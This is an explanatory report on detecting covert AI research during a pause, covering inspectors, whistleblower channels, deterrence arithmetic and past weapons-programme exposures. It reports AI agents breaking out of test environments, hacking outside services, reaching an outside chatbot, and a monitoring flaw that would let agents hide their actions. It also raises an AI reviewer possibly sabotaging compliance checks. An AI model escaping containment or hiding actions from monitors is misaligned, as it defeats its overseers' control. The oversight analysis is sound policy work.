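# Resident Inspectors and Whistleblower Channels for Detecting Covert AI Research During a Pause

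## What a research pause would forbid, and why a breach is hard to see

A research pause is a binding order to stop specified work that improves frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), especially work that AI systems do themselves. Covert continuation means carrying on this prohibited research after the pause begins and hiding it from the enforcers. Enforcers can look for it with technical tools, such as monitors on AI chips. They can also rely on resident inspectors, who are officials working full time inside a company, and on employees who report what they see through a protected whistleblower channel.

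No government had put a research pause into force by late October 2026. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes how governments might verify one. The closest thing to a trial is two pauses that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, imposed on itself in August and September 2026.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, along with four services that Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) did not name. On 18 August, OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning (training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and a scoring rule rewards the good ones) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement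 learning run stayed on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Many other workloads were waiting for more secure computing environments, and OpenAI moved safety work and alignment work (making AI systems behave as intended) there first.

OpenAI named no one outside the company who could check its account. Its post states only an intention "to involve external organizations" at some later stage, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) relayed what the company told reporters. Nothing suggests that the account was false, but outsiders could not tell from these two sources if it were.

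The September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent (a model that uses tools and acts over many steps) found a way to reach an outside chatbot during a search exercise that was supposed to run offline. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Inference means running an existing model, so the pause covered much more than training. OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met the two conditions for lifting the pause: confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (staging attacks on its own systems to find weak points).

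That pause ended on 1 October, when OpenAI resumed training, but the company did not announce this until 23 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said that the restart came 11 days after the pause began and included internal inference. The announcement therefore came 22 days after the restart, twice as long as the pause had lasted. Anyone relying only on the September statement would have believed for those three weeks that the pause still held. No order bound OpenAI, so the delay broke no rule, but it suggests how little an outsider can learn about a pause from the company observing it.

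### What the order would cover

AI-driven AI research looks much like ordinary software work. A researcher gives an agent a goal, such as reaching the same model performance with 10% less computation. The agent proposes a change to the training method, writes the code, launches a short run on a few chips, reads the result and tries something else. Many copies of the agent can do this at once, including overnight. Scher writes that frontier companies are trying to automate their engineers' and researchers' work in this way, though people remain important to it. He expects the balance to shift substantially towards AI within several years.

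A pause would target that loop, and presumably people doing the same work by hand. Scher deliberately leaves open exactly where to draw the line. His analysis builds on a draft international agreement under which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would have to stop frontier capabilities research but could keep serving their existing models. The draft also has a middle category of controlled research, which companies could do under monitoring. A government would probably let them fix security holes and do safety research too. OpenAI allowed both when it paused voluntarily, and a pause that blocked security fixes would be hard to defend.

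These exemptions cause problems because permitted and prohibited work share the same staff, chips and code. The smaller training runs that OpenAI kept going in August were meant to assess model behaviour and validate safeguards, but a run to try out a better training method would have looked much the same. In the red-teaming before the October restart, teams of agents tried to break out of their restricted environments, which is inference with tool use. If the agents ran on OpenAI's most capable models, a literal reading of the pause would have forbidden the test on which its lifting depended. OpenAI could settle such a point in a meeting, whereas a regulator would have to anticipate it and settle it in the text of the order.

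### Why research leaves fewer traces than a training run

Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, housed in data centres that are hard to hide. Research can take very little computing power, because a new method may need only a page of code and a few short runs. This work may not be visible from outside the building.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two openly documented language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. All 36 innovations concern pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. Where the original papers gave enough detail, Barnett estimated the total number of arithmetic operations in each innovation's experiments and the speed of the hardware used. He then assessed how many of the innovations would have stayed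 within various compute limits.

About half of the entries would have fitted under a cap of eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. About the same share would have fitted under a cap on total operations set at the amount that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which Scher puts at around 10^21. On Barnett's conversion of roughly 10^15 operations per second for each H100, eight of them would perform that many operations in about a day and a half at full speed, or several days at realistic speeds. Some entries needed even less computing power. The Transformer, the design underlying nearly all current language models, was developed on a single machine with eight older chips, which together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

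Scher argues from this finding that such research is nearly undetectable from outside. Eight H100s are more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

Scher himself raises a serious objection, which is that ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at scale. He cites Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, two senior Google researchers, on how often this happens, and a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, which found that the benefit of several of the most consequential innovations differs between small and large training runs. If so, anyone who wants to advance the frontier would need far more computing power and would be easier to detect.

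Barnett concedes much of this. Only some of the papers in his list include large-scale tests. He counts published successes and leaves out the failed experiments behind them, and his list takes in nothing that closed companies such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind developed and kept to themselves. The requirements are also growing: the hardware behind a typical innovation has roughly doubled each year, and if that continues the median will reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. One consideration pulls the other way. The researchers in his sample had little reason to economise, and people working under a limit would learn to do more with less. (Both authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, and Scher is the lead author of the draft agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, so neither comes to the subject as a neutral party. Barnett's estimates do rest largely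 on published papers that others can recheck.)

The need to validate small-scale results should reassure an enforcer quite a lot about a secret laboratory with a handful of chips, but much less about a frontier company under a pause. Such a company would keep a large stock of chips to serve its customers, and an experiment on 1,000 H100s would still be, on Barnett's figures, ten to a hundred times smaller than the training of a frontier model in 2025. Its researchers could also collect promising small-scale results throughout the pause and validate them once it was over.

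The agents' own thinking is even harder to identify. When an agent reasons about a new training method and writes the code for it, the chips are running inference, just as they do when a customer asks for help with a spreadsheet. Scher suggests that automated classifiers might tell training from inference by power draw and memory use, but he doubts that most realistic definitions of prohibited research would map onto anything so simple.

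Inside the company, by contrast, a breach would leave written evidence. Research is difficult, as Scher points out, and people who do it benefit from writing down their ideas and results. There will be code changes, experiment logs, meeting notes and agents' transcripts. Detecting the breach therefore requires someone who has access to these records, can understand them and is free to report what they find. That is the main reason to consider inspectors and informants, and both are among the 28 verification mechanisms that Scher catalogues.

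Even a company's internal logs can be incomplete, and an inspector who relies on them will miss whatever they leave out. OpenAI says that until the summer of 2026 it did not monitor all of its training and inference runs that used tools. In the incident of 20 September, the automatic shut-off failed to trigger, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert, NDTV Profit reported. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review separate from the pauses. They found several flaws, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to BNN Bloomberg.

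### Three kinds of breach, and who could see them

A company can break a pause in at least three ways, and they call for different witnesses.

A company's leaders may decide to continue the research in secret, perhaps because they suspect that a competitor is doing so. This is the hardest case for a resident inspector, because the people running the project also decide who gets a badge, which team gets which chips and what the inspector is shown, and they can move the work to rented machines elsewhere. An inspector with independent access to computing records might still notice chips with no declared use, or well-known researchers with no visible project. The staff doing the work are better placed to expose it because they know what it is. But they must be able to report it to someone outside the company, since a report to an internal hotline would go to the people accused.

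A team may also continue banned research without the leaders' knowledge. The leaders then have strong reason to uncover it, because the company would probably be held responsible for the breach. They can open the accounts to the inspector and review each group's computing use. An internal reporting channel can also work, since the person receiving the report is not involved in the breach. But a few researchers using some AI agents and running experiments on eight chips would barely show up in a large company's records, so detection depends heavily on colleagues who work close to them.

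A firm may also cross an unclear line gradually and without meaning to. Suppose a safety team trains small models to test a monitoring method and happens to find a technique that makes the models learn faster. Another team uses the technique for a permitted update, then improves on it. This is prohibited research, but it isn't covert continuation unless someone realises what has happened and decides to keep quiet. Employees see all of it but have no reason to report it, because it looks like their normal work. An inspector who checks research plans against the wording of the order is more likely to catch it, provided he or she can tell a borderline project from a forbidden one, which is also hard.

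Nobody knows how common each kind of breach would be. Scher describes established AI companies as generally law-abiding, and if he is right, drift and stray teams would account for more breaches than secret projects ordered by company leaders. But the secret projects would probably be the most dangerous, since leaders can assign the company's best people and most of its chips to them.

Automation also makes covert projects harder to catch. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier research. As long as the work needs human experts, a covert project needs some of these people, and each is a possible informant. Scher argues that once AI systems can do most of the research themselves, only computing power is necessary. A project that once took fifty people might then take five, whom the leaders could choose for their loyalty.

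## What the written proposals claim, and the arithmetic of detection

Scher groups his 28 mechanisms by target. Some would uncover covert projects, and others would monitor declared organisations, meaning companies and laboratories whose legitimate work is close to prohibited research. The rest deal with chips and with the spread of models and know-how. Within each group, he lists the mechanisms from highest to lowest priority, after weighing privacy, cost and difficulty against likely effectiveness. He calls this ranking informal. It is not based on scores or trials, and the first six entries for declared organisations are in nearly alphabetical order, so small differences in rank probably mean little.

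### The mechanisms that rely on people

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways of finding a covert project. He wants secure, anonymous channels for whistleblowers and, if possible, strong incentives modelled on the US securities regulator's practice of paying informants a share of the penalties it collects. He would also offer asylum to informants and their families. Whistleblower channels are easy to set up and hard to misuse for political repression, a risk he sees in many of the other mechanisms.

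In interviews, inspectors would ask researchers with the relevant expertise whether they had done prohibited work since the ban began. An official from the researcher's country might sit in to prevent misconduct. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its inspectors a right to interview staff at the sites they visit. An interview might get information from someone who would never contact a hotline, but it does little against someone prepared to lie. Scher suggests polygraphs as an extra signal but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening.

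Resident auditors come second on the list for declared organisations. They would work full time inside selected companies, as US nuclear inspectors have done at power plants since 1978. The three-sentence entry does not specify what the auditors would read, whom they could question or how they would recognise a breach. In his conclusion, Scher names automated code review and automated monitoring of inference as the best methods for a declared company, and does not mention auditors. He also describes an arrangement in which the company keeps records and hands them over on request. Companies would find this easier to accept, but it would give weaker evidence.

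At least five employees from different divisions would periodically sign attestations that no prohibited research was under way or planned. Scher considers this cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary, who could presumably choose signatories who knew nothing. His model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which requires US chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their company's accounts and threatens criminal penalties for false statements. Attestations might work better on a company drifting into a breach than on one hiding it, because signatories who could face prosecution would have a reason to ask what their colleagues were doing.

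### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts several of these ideas into legal language. The catalogue builds on this draft. Under Article IX of the agreement, each country would have an agency that gets to know researchers working near the boundary, tells them where it is and penalises those who cross it. An international body could interview these researchers, track where they work and place auditors from the United States and China in high-risk organisations.

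Article IX also calls for a secure way to report accidental discoveries. A safety team that stumbled on a faster way to train models could then report it before another team began to use it. The draft does not promise the safety team immunity, which its members would probably want before coming forward.

Scher and colleagues add up the contributors named for six well-known models and get 2,708. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Perhaps a few hundred of these are critical to frontier development. An agency could plausibly keep in touch with 5,000 people, but it would struggle with the roughly 70,000 who attend the main AI conferences and could not keep up with the millions who have basic technical skills.

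Article X protects informants, whether they are employees, contractors, suppliers or public officials, along with relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. Governments would have to prevent retaliation, from dismissal to imprisonment, and any non-disclosure agreement that obstructed a report would be void. Mistreating an informant would breach the treaty. Governments would also offer asylum and arrange safe passage. Scher and colleagues included these provisions because the international safeguards on nuclear material do not protect informants from their own governments.

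They left out payments, which some might see as "paying citizens to defect on their own countries". That objection is much weaker under a national order, where a government would pay its own citizens to report a company. Asylum would also matter less, unless the government was secretly involved in the breach.

A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice. The treaty's executive council would have to approve the visit by consensus, and the host country would then have 24 hours to grant access. Since the council's first members would be the United States and China, either could apparently veto an inspection of itself. During the 24 hours, officials could watch the site and search anyone leaving, which would make it hard to remove a rack of chips, but a research group could delete its experiment logs in minutes. An inspector who already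 worked in the building would not need the council's approval or have to wait for access.

### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes much more access and makes much stronger claims about what it would achieve. The commentary credits the premise to Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher. The US and China would place inspectors inside each other's frontier companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computing use. The inspectors would see about as much as a company's head of information security but could not change anything. According to the commentary, watching for banned training runs or prohibited research "may be largely trivial with human inspectors".

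That is true only if the company's logs are complete, the inspectors understand them, there is no hidden site, and rival governments accept the loss of secrets.

AI Frontiers says the logs inspectors would need largely exist already. It says most AI companies record employees' screens and keystrokes and constantly save logs of experiments and computing jobs, so inspectors would need little more than permission to read them. The gaps in OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 give reason to doubt this. OpenAI had no inspectors to deceive at the time, and a company that did want to deceive them could choose what went into the logs.

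Inspectors on the premises could fill some of the gaps by questioning employees and examining the hardware. Scher lists stronger remedies, such as a cryptographically signed ledger of a company's code, which would reveal later tampering, and secure workrooms where researchers cannot bring personal devices, though both would have to be built.

Understanding the logs is a separate difficulty. AI Frontiers proposes that inspectors direct AI agents, either the company's own or trusted ones from outside, to search the logs and flag possible violations. Using the company's own agents would mean trusting a search tool built by the company under inspection. Scher warns that any AI reviewing code for compliance might be open to manipulation or might try to sabotage the review.

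Inspectors could also start with the jobs that use the most computing power and ask whether they are capabilities research. This is a sensible way to find a large training run, and AI Frontiers reasonably compares hiding one to getting a plane off a runway without air traffic control noticing. But an experiment with a new method may need only eight H100s, which would put it near the bottom of the inspectors' list at a company with hundreds of thousands of chips.

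AI Frontiers proposes auditing the few companies that make AI chips, comparing their production and sales with the computing power that visible projects declare, and checking satellite images and electricity use to rule out hidden sites. Scher and colleagues also think the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. They believe intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Scher calls secret data centres the hardest problem.

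Small errors in the chip count would matter. If a country had chips equivalent to a million H100s and its records were 99% accurate, the equivalent of 10,000 H100s would be unaccounted for, enough to run ten experiments at once on 1,000 each. AI Frontiers claims only that large hidden projects would come to light, which may well be right but does not rule out a smaller hidden research site.

The reply to concerns about secrets is that few remain. Researchers move between companies, publish papers and discuss breakthroughs on internal chat, and a determined state can bribe employees or break into networks. AI Frontiers adds that both governments would have reason to accept inspection, since reckless development in either country could harm both. But if espionage worked that well, each government could already see most of the work in the other's laboratories, and inspectors would add little.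 More likely, spies get some of the secrets and governments care a good deal about the rest. Scher and colleagues list leaks among the drawbacks of their treaty and would allow foreign inspectors less physical access at sensitive sites.

Foreign inspectors would also learn the methods that a pause is meant to keep from spreading. An important training technique can be simple enough for an inspector to remember and take home without copying a file. If either government refused inspection, AI Frontiers proposes falling back on export controls and sabotage, which might slow a rival but would not verify compliance. A national pause avoids most of these problems because a government could send its own citizens into its own companies. It would mainly have to keep trade secrets from reaching competitors.

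### How likely detection must be

No inspection regime finds every breach, so an enforcer needs to know how good its inspections must be to discourage cheating. Game theorists have worked on this question since the 1960s, when the US arms control agency commissioned studies of inspection. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the models that followed, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may cheat.

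The simplest condition for deterrence follows from three outcomes, which Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out for a country under an arms control treaty. Applied to a company under a pause, they are as follows. If the company complies, its payoff is zero. If it cheats and escapes detection, it gains g. If it cheats and the inspectors catch it, it loses L. With a detection probability of p, cheating brings the company on average

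(1 − p) × g − p × L.

This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

p > g / (g + L).

Suppose that secret research would be worth $10 billion to a company. If being caught would cost it $1 billion, the probability of detection must exceed 10/11, or about 0.91, to deter it. If being caught would cost it $30 billion, the probability need only exceed 10/40, or 0.25. These illustrative figures show how far a heavy penalty can make up for imperfect inspection. No plausible arrangement of inspectors and informants could be relied on to find 91% of breaches, but finding 25% might be achievable.

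The formula is easy to misapply because L is the company's net loss, after subtracting any benefit it keeps. Even if a regulator seizes the profits, the researchers still know what they learned. If the company keeps its $10 billion advantage and pays a fine of F, the condition for deterrence becomes p > g/F. A $30 billion fine then deters the company only if the probability of detection is above one in three, and a $1 billion fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

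The gain may also be much larger than $10 billion, because a pause makes cheating more valuable when competitors who comply are standing still. Leaders who believed that a secret lead would be worth $1 trillion would not be deterred by a $30 billion loss unless the detection probability exceeded 0.97. However, Scher thinks that prison sentences are plausible under a treaty, and prison may matter more to the manager who decides whether to cheat than any fine on the company. He guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls that figure speculative.

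False alarms weaken deterrence, because a company that may suffer for a breach it did not commit has less to gain from complying. In the version of the model with false alarms, Avenhaus gives them a probability α and a cost f to the innocent party. The detection probability must then exceed (g + αf)/(g + L). If a wrongful shutdown had a 20% chance of happening and would cost the company $5 billion, the threshold in the $30 billion example would rise from 0.25 to 0.275. This increase is small, but false alarms could be more common than that if permitted and prohibited research look alike under a pause.

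The inspectors' own incentives cause further trouble. Suppose that inspectors can choose whether to inspect, and that inspections sometimes cause damaging false alarms. If every company complied, inspections would produce only false alarms, and inspectors would be tempted to stop. Companies would notice and begin to cheat. In this model, companies end up cheating some of the time. Avenhaus's formula for how often they cheat does not include the penalty, because a higher penalty lets inspectors inspect less often, which cancels its effect on companies. Spengler, of the University of York, recounts that the political scientist George Tsebelis reached the same conclusion about crime and policing.

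An inspector can deter violations by announcing a policy in advance and sticking to it. In Avenhaus's model, the inspected party does best to comply when the inspector credibly commits to inspecting every time, with a well-chosen false alarm rate. A permanent posting is this kind of commitment because people will notice if an agency withdraws a resident inspector, whereas it can quietly stop ordering visits. This favours resident inspectors over inspections on request, however likely a resident is to spot a particular breach.

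### How many insiders it takes

The detection probability depends partly on how many people know about a breach. Suppose that k insiders know and that each has a probability r of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is

1 − (1 − r)^k.

The table assumes r = 2%, which is not a measured rate. The last column combines this formula with the deterrence condition to give the penalty needed to deter a company that stood to gain $10 billion, if informants were the only means of detection and every report led to the penalty.

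| Insiders who know | Chance of a report within a year | Loss needed to deter a $10 billion gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | $94 billion |
| 10 | 18% | $45 billion |
| 50 | 64% | $5.7 billion |
| 200 | 98% | $0.2 billion |

On these numbers, a secret project with ten staff has a good chance of lasting a year, but one with 200 has almost no chance. If automation shrank a team of fifty to five, the chance of a report would fall from 64% to 10%, and the necessary penalty would be about sixteen times larger. To restore the 64%, each of the five would need to have an 18% chance of reporting each year, nine times the original rate.

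The formula probably overstates how risky large projects are, because insiders do not decide independently. Leaders choose people they trust, and those people share a manager, a financial interest in the company and perhaps a belief that the rival is cheating too. According to AI Frontiers, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies urged the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Many of them might report a breach, but a company's leaders would often know or could guess which employees held such views, and could leave them out of the project.

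If half of all secret projects employed only loyalists, who never report, and each member of the other projects had a 4% chance of reporting, the average chance per member would still be 2%. But the chance of a report from a team of fifty would fall from 64% to about 43%, and it could never exceed 50%, however large the teams became.

Companies can also divide knowledge of a project among their staff. An engineer who speeds up some code, or a technician who allocates chips, may not know that the work belongs to a banned project. Such people do not count towards k even though they are on the payroll. Those who do understand may each wait for someone else to speak. Independence can also fail in the other direction, since one person's report may encourage colleagues to confirm it, and an investigator can then question everyone else.

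### Leak rates from past scandals

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) estimates how often people give away secrets, and its rates are far below 2%. Grimes wanted to show that hoaxes as large as a faked moon landing could not have stayed hidden. He used three real cases: PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. For each, he took the number of people involved and the years until exposure, assumed that exposure was at least 50% likely by then, and solved for the leak rate per person.

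He obtained about 4 in a million per year for PRISM and for Tuskegee, and 245 in a million for the FBI. The assumed 2% is about 80 times the FBI rate and nearly 5,000 times the PRISM rate. At the FBI rate, a team of fifty would have a 1.2% chance of exposure in a year, and the loss needed to deter a $10 billion gain would exceed $800 billion. At the PRISM rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure. If these rates applied to a research pause, a whistleblower channel would hardly be worth having.

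But Grimes deliberately chose figures that favour the conspirators. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as if they knew about PRISM, and he used the modern staff of the entire US Public Health Service for Tuskegee. For the FBI he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 agents worked on the hair comparisons at the centre of the scandal. Using 28 in his formula raises the FBI rate to about 0.4% a year, which would give a team of fifty roughly a 20% chance of exposure each year. This correction is rough because the problems went beyond hair analysis, but it shows that the result depends heavily on who counts as an insider. The corrected rate is still well below 2%. PRISM would give a rate of 2% only if about six people had known.

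Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only conspiracies that came to light. Nobody can count the secrets that were kept, and leaving them out makes leaks seem more common than they are. The inflated staff numbers have the opposite effect. Grimes acknowledges the bias from omitting kept secrets but thinks his cautious choices outweigh it. We can't check this with only three very different cases.

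A critic in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) also called the input values "completely unsupportable" and several equations flawed. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, fixed the equations for conspiracies whose membership changes over time and maintained that his conclusions, which assume constant membership, still held. The correction did not address the inputs or remove the assumption of independence, which he kept when he restated the model in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*. The yearly hazard in that paper has the same form as the informant formula, so selecting members for loyalty and dividing knowledge among them undermine both.

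Hagen reports another objection, more useful to an enforcer, from the philosopher M Dentith, who argues that the people who exposed the three scandals were not conspirators. Edward Snowden discovered and disclosed the surveillance programmes. Peter Buxtun learned of the Tuskegee study through his job at the Public Health Service, and Frederic Whitehurst revealed FBI misconduct in which he had taken no part. Hagen replies that all three nonetheless worked in or for the institutions concerned. In an AI company, then, the most likely informant may be someone on a neighbouring team who wonders why a group of well-known researchers has no visible project. Such a person counts towards k, and leaders cannot screen neighbouring teams as carefully as the covert team.

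The rate that matters for enforcement is the chance that an insider makes a report and the recipient acts on it. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, which Grimes notes they ignored. Buxtun went to the press after his managers failed to take his concerns seriously. If half of all reports were ignored, a rate of 2% would fall to 1%, and a team of fifty would face a 39% chance of detection in a year instead of 64%.

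## How covert weapons and science programmes came to light

Buxtun and Whitehurst reported wrongdoing inside publicly known institutions. Governments have also hidden entire weapons programmes that they had promised not to run, and Iraq did so while inspectors were visiting the country. Inspectors, defectors and historians have since described how several of these programmes were exposed.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

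The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since March 1975, forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Britain's draft would also have banned research on them and provided for on-site inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to Leitenberg's testimony to the US Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). A Soviet laboratory could therefore describe weapons work as permitted research, and no foreigner had a right to go in and check.

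Soviet leaders approved a large expansion of their programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the treaty. It came to occupy 40 to 50 facilities. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that did much of the work, employed several thousand scientists and technicians, according to *Vladimir Pasechnik* (Wright, 2001). Few of them knew about the whole programme. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked clearance to know about the main decisions on biological weapons, according to a National Defense University paper.

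Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a secret biological weapons programme long before they had a witness. Anthrax escaped from a weapons factory at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and by the mid-1980s British and American intelligence had gathered much more evidence. But Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the later visits, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that it took a defector to get the attention of senior policymakers. The defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad and fled to Britain in late 1989. By then the Soviet Union had been breaking the Biological Weapons Convention for 14 years.

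If 3,000 people knew, applying Grimes's method to those 14 years gives a leak rate of about 17 in a million per person per year, far below the 2% assumed for AI employees. The Soviet state punished disclosure much more harshly than any AI company could, so this rate is a poor guide to how employees would behave under a pause. The case does show, however, that a large staff does not guarantee an early leak.

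The British and American governments confronted Moscow in March 1990 and raised the matter up to fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Leitenberg concludes from Politburo papers that he knew about it. But Gorbachev invited a joint team to visit Biopreparat, and in January 1991 the team went to four institutes that Pasechnik knew well.

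The talks about access had lasted long enough for the hosts to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol test chambers. At Koltsovo, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said that explosive test chambers were for agricultural projects and that enclosed mills were for grinding salt. The visitors could not examine documents and had to argue about taking samples.

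Kelly and his colleagues were specialists with a defector's description to guide them, and they did not believe these explanations. But they could not disprove them, because much of the equipment could conceivably have had a peaceful use. Kelly concedes that neither these visits nor later ones produced a "smoking gun". One of their best leads was the admission about smallpox, which people doing the work made before their superiors intervened.

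Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side, later confirmed that the hosts had deceived the team. Known in the West as Ken Alibek, he defected to the United States in 1992. His account of the organisation was broader than Pasechnik's and helped the visitors judge what they had seen.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. Russia agreed to more visits, and the joint team went to four sites in 1993 and 1994. At three of them it found signs of weapons work since 1975, including large production halls in hardened buildings and space for weapons-filling lines. But the Russians defined each site by its legal boundaries, so the team could not fully explore neighbouring buildings that also worried it.

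The team never got into the military laboratories, and the process collapsed in 1996. Western specialists came to disagree about whether the Russian programme was running, dormant or beyond revival. *The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg, Zilinskas and Kuhn, 2012) finds that Britain and the United States never obtained clear evidence that Gorbachev had managed to end the programme. When Leitenberg testified in 2014, three Ministry of Defence facilities were still closed to outsiders.

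Moscow had insisted on visits in return, some of which were to private companies. Pfizer, the American drug maker, was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene before it would let the Russians in. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to harm commercial interests. Even so, the industry's hostility contributed to the US decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the treaty. An AI company would probably object at least as strongly to opening its code, so a government would need the power to require it.

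### Iraq's undeclared enrichment

Iraq had promised under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies such promises, checked only the materials and installations that Iraq declared. Baute (2004), in *Timeline Iraq*, admits that a secret weapons programme went undetected for a decade under this system. Baute ran the agency's Iraq office, so he had no reason to exaggerate the failure. Much of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre. Inspectors visited the centre's declared facilities but had no right to enter the undeclared buildings.

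Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme came to light because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. In April 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors access to any person, document or technology they asked for. Iraq cleaned up its enrichment facilities before the inspectors arrived, but surprise visits, analysis of dust particles and intelligence from other governments forced it to reveal parts of the programme by that summer.

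The inspectors also needed different skills. According to Physics Today (1992), the agency's regular staff knew mainly about civilian nuclear fuel, so the new teams included specialists in weapons design and enrichment. Experience in accounting for declared uranium would not have helped inspectors much in recognising bomb parts.

Iraq kept up some of its denials for another four years. It insisted that its centrifuge work had been at Tuwaitha, and confirmed only in 1995 that the work had been in Baghdad's northern suburbs, as the IAEA had long believed. Until that summer it also denied that the Al Atheer complex was its centre for turning nuclear material into weapons, although the inspectors had already had the complex destroyed. They could act on a strong inference because the Security Council had authorised them to, whereas Kelly's team in Russia could only write a report.

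### The growth media that Iraq could not explain

The Security Council set up a separate body, UNSCOM, to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Iraq told UNSCOM that ten people had done some basic military research in biology, written ten papers and stopped in 1990. Interviews and inspections convinced UNSCOM that Iraq's declarations were "fundamentally wrong", as Britain's Iraq Inquiry later recounted.

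Much of the case against Iraq came from purchase and usage records. In April 1995, UNSCOM (1995) reported that an Iraqi state agency had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media, a nutrient for growing bacteria, in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. By Iraq's own account, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed the product for only four or five. The media also came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, although hospitals normally buy packets of a kilogram or less because an opened package spoils quickly.

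Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage. Iraq said it had sent the other 17 to provincial hospitals, and that rioters there had destroyed all of it, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf war. Iraq had earlier produced documents to support part of this story, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

Other evidence came from a plant called Al Hakam. Iraq claimed that it made animal feed, but had built it in great secrecy, fitted it with costly air filters that a feed plant would not need, and falsified import papers for some of the equipment. UNSCOM had 16 cameras at Al Hakam by then, but they could record only what the plant was doing in 1995, not what it had done in 1990. UNSCOM concluded only that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had made biological agents.

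UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) records that on 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted to an offensive programme that had produced biological agents in large quantities, but denied having put any into weapons. On 7 August, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law General Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Ten days later, Iraq admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August, the inspectors obtained a large cache of documents.

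UNSCOM's inspectors worked out without an informant that Iraq had a biological weapons programme, and Iraq first admitted to it five weeks before Kamel defected. The US intelligence estimate of 2002 credited UNSCOM's evidence on growth media with forcing that admission, according to *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a 2004 US report on the pre-war intelligence. Kelly's account, that Iraq, like the Soviet Union, wholly denied its programme until a defector credibly described it, is therefore not quite right.

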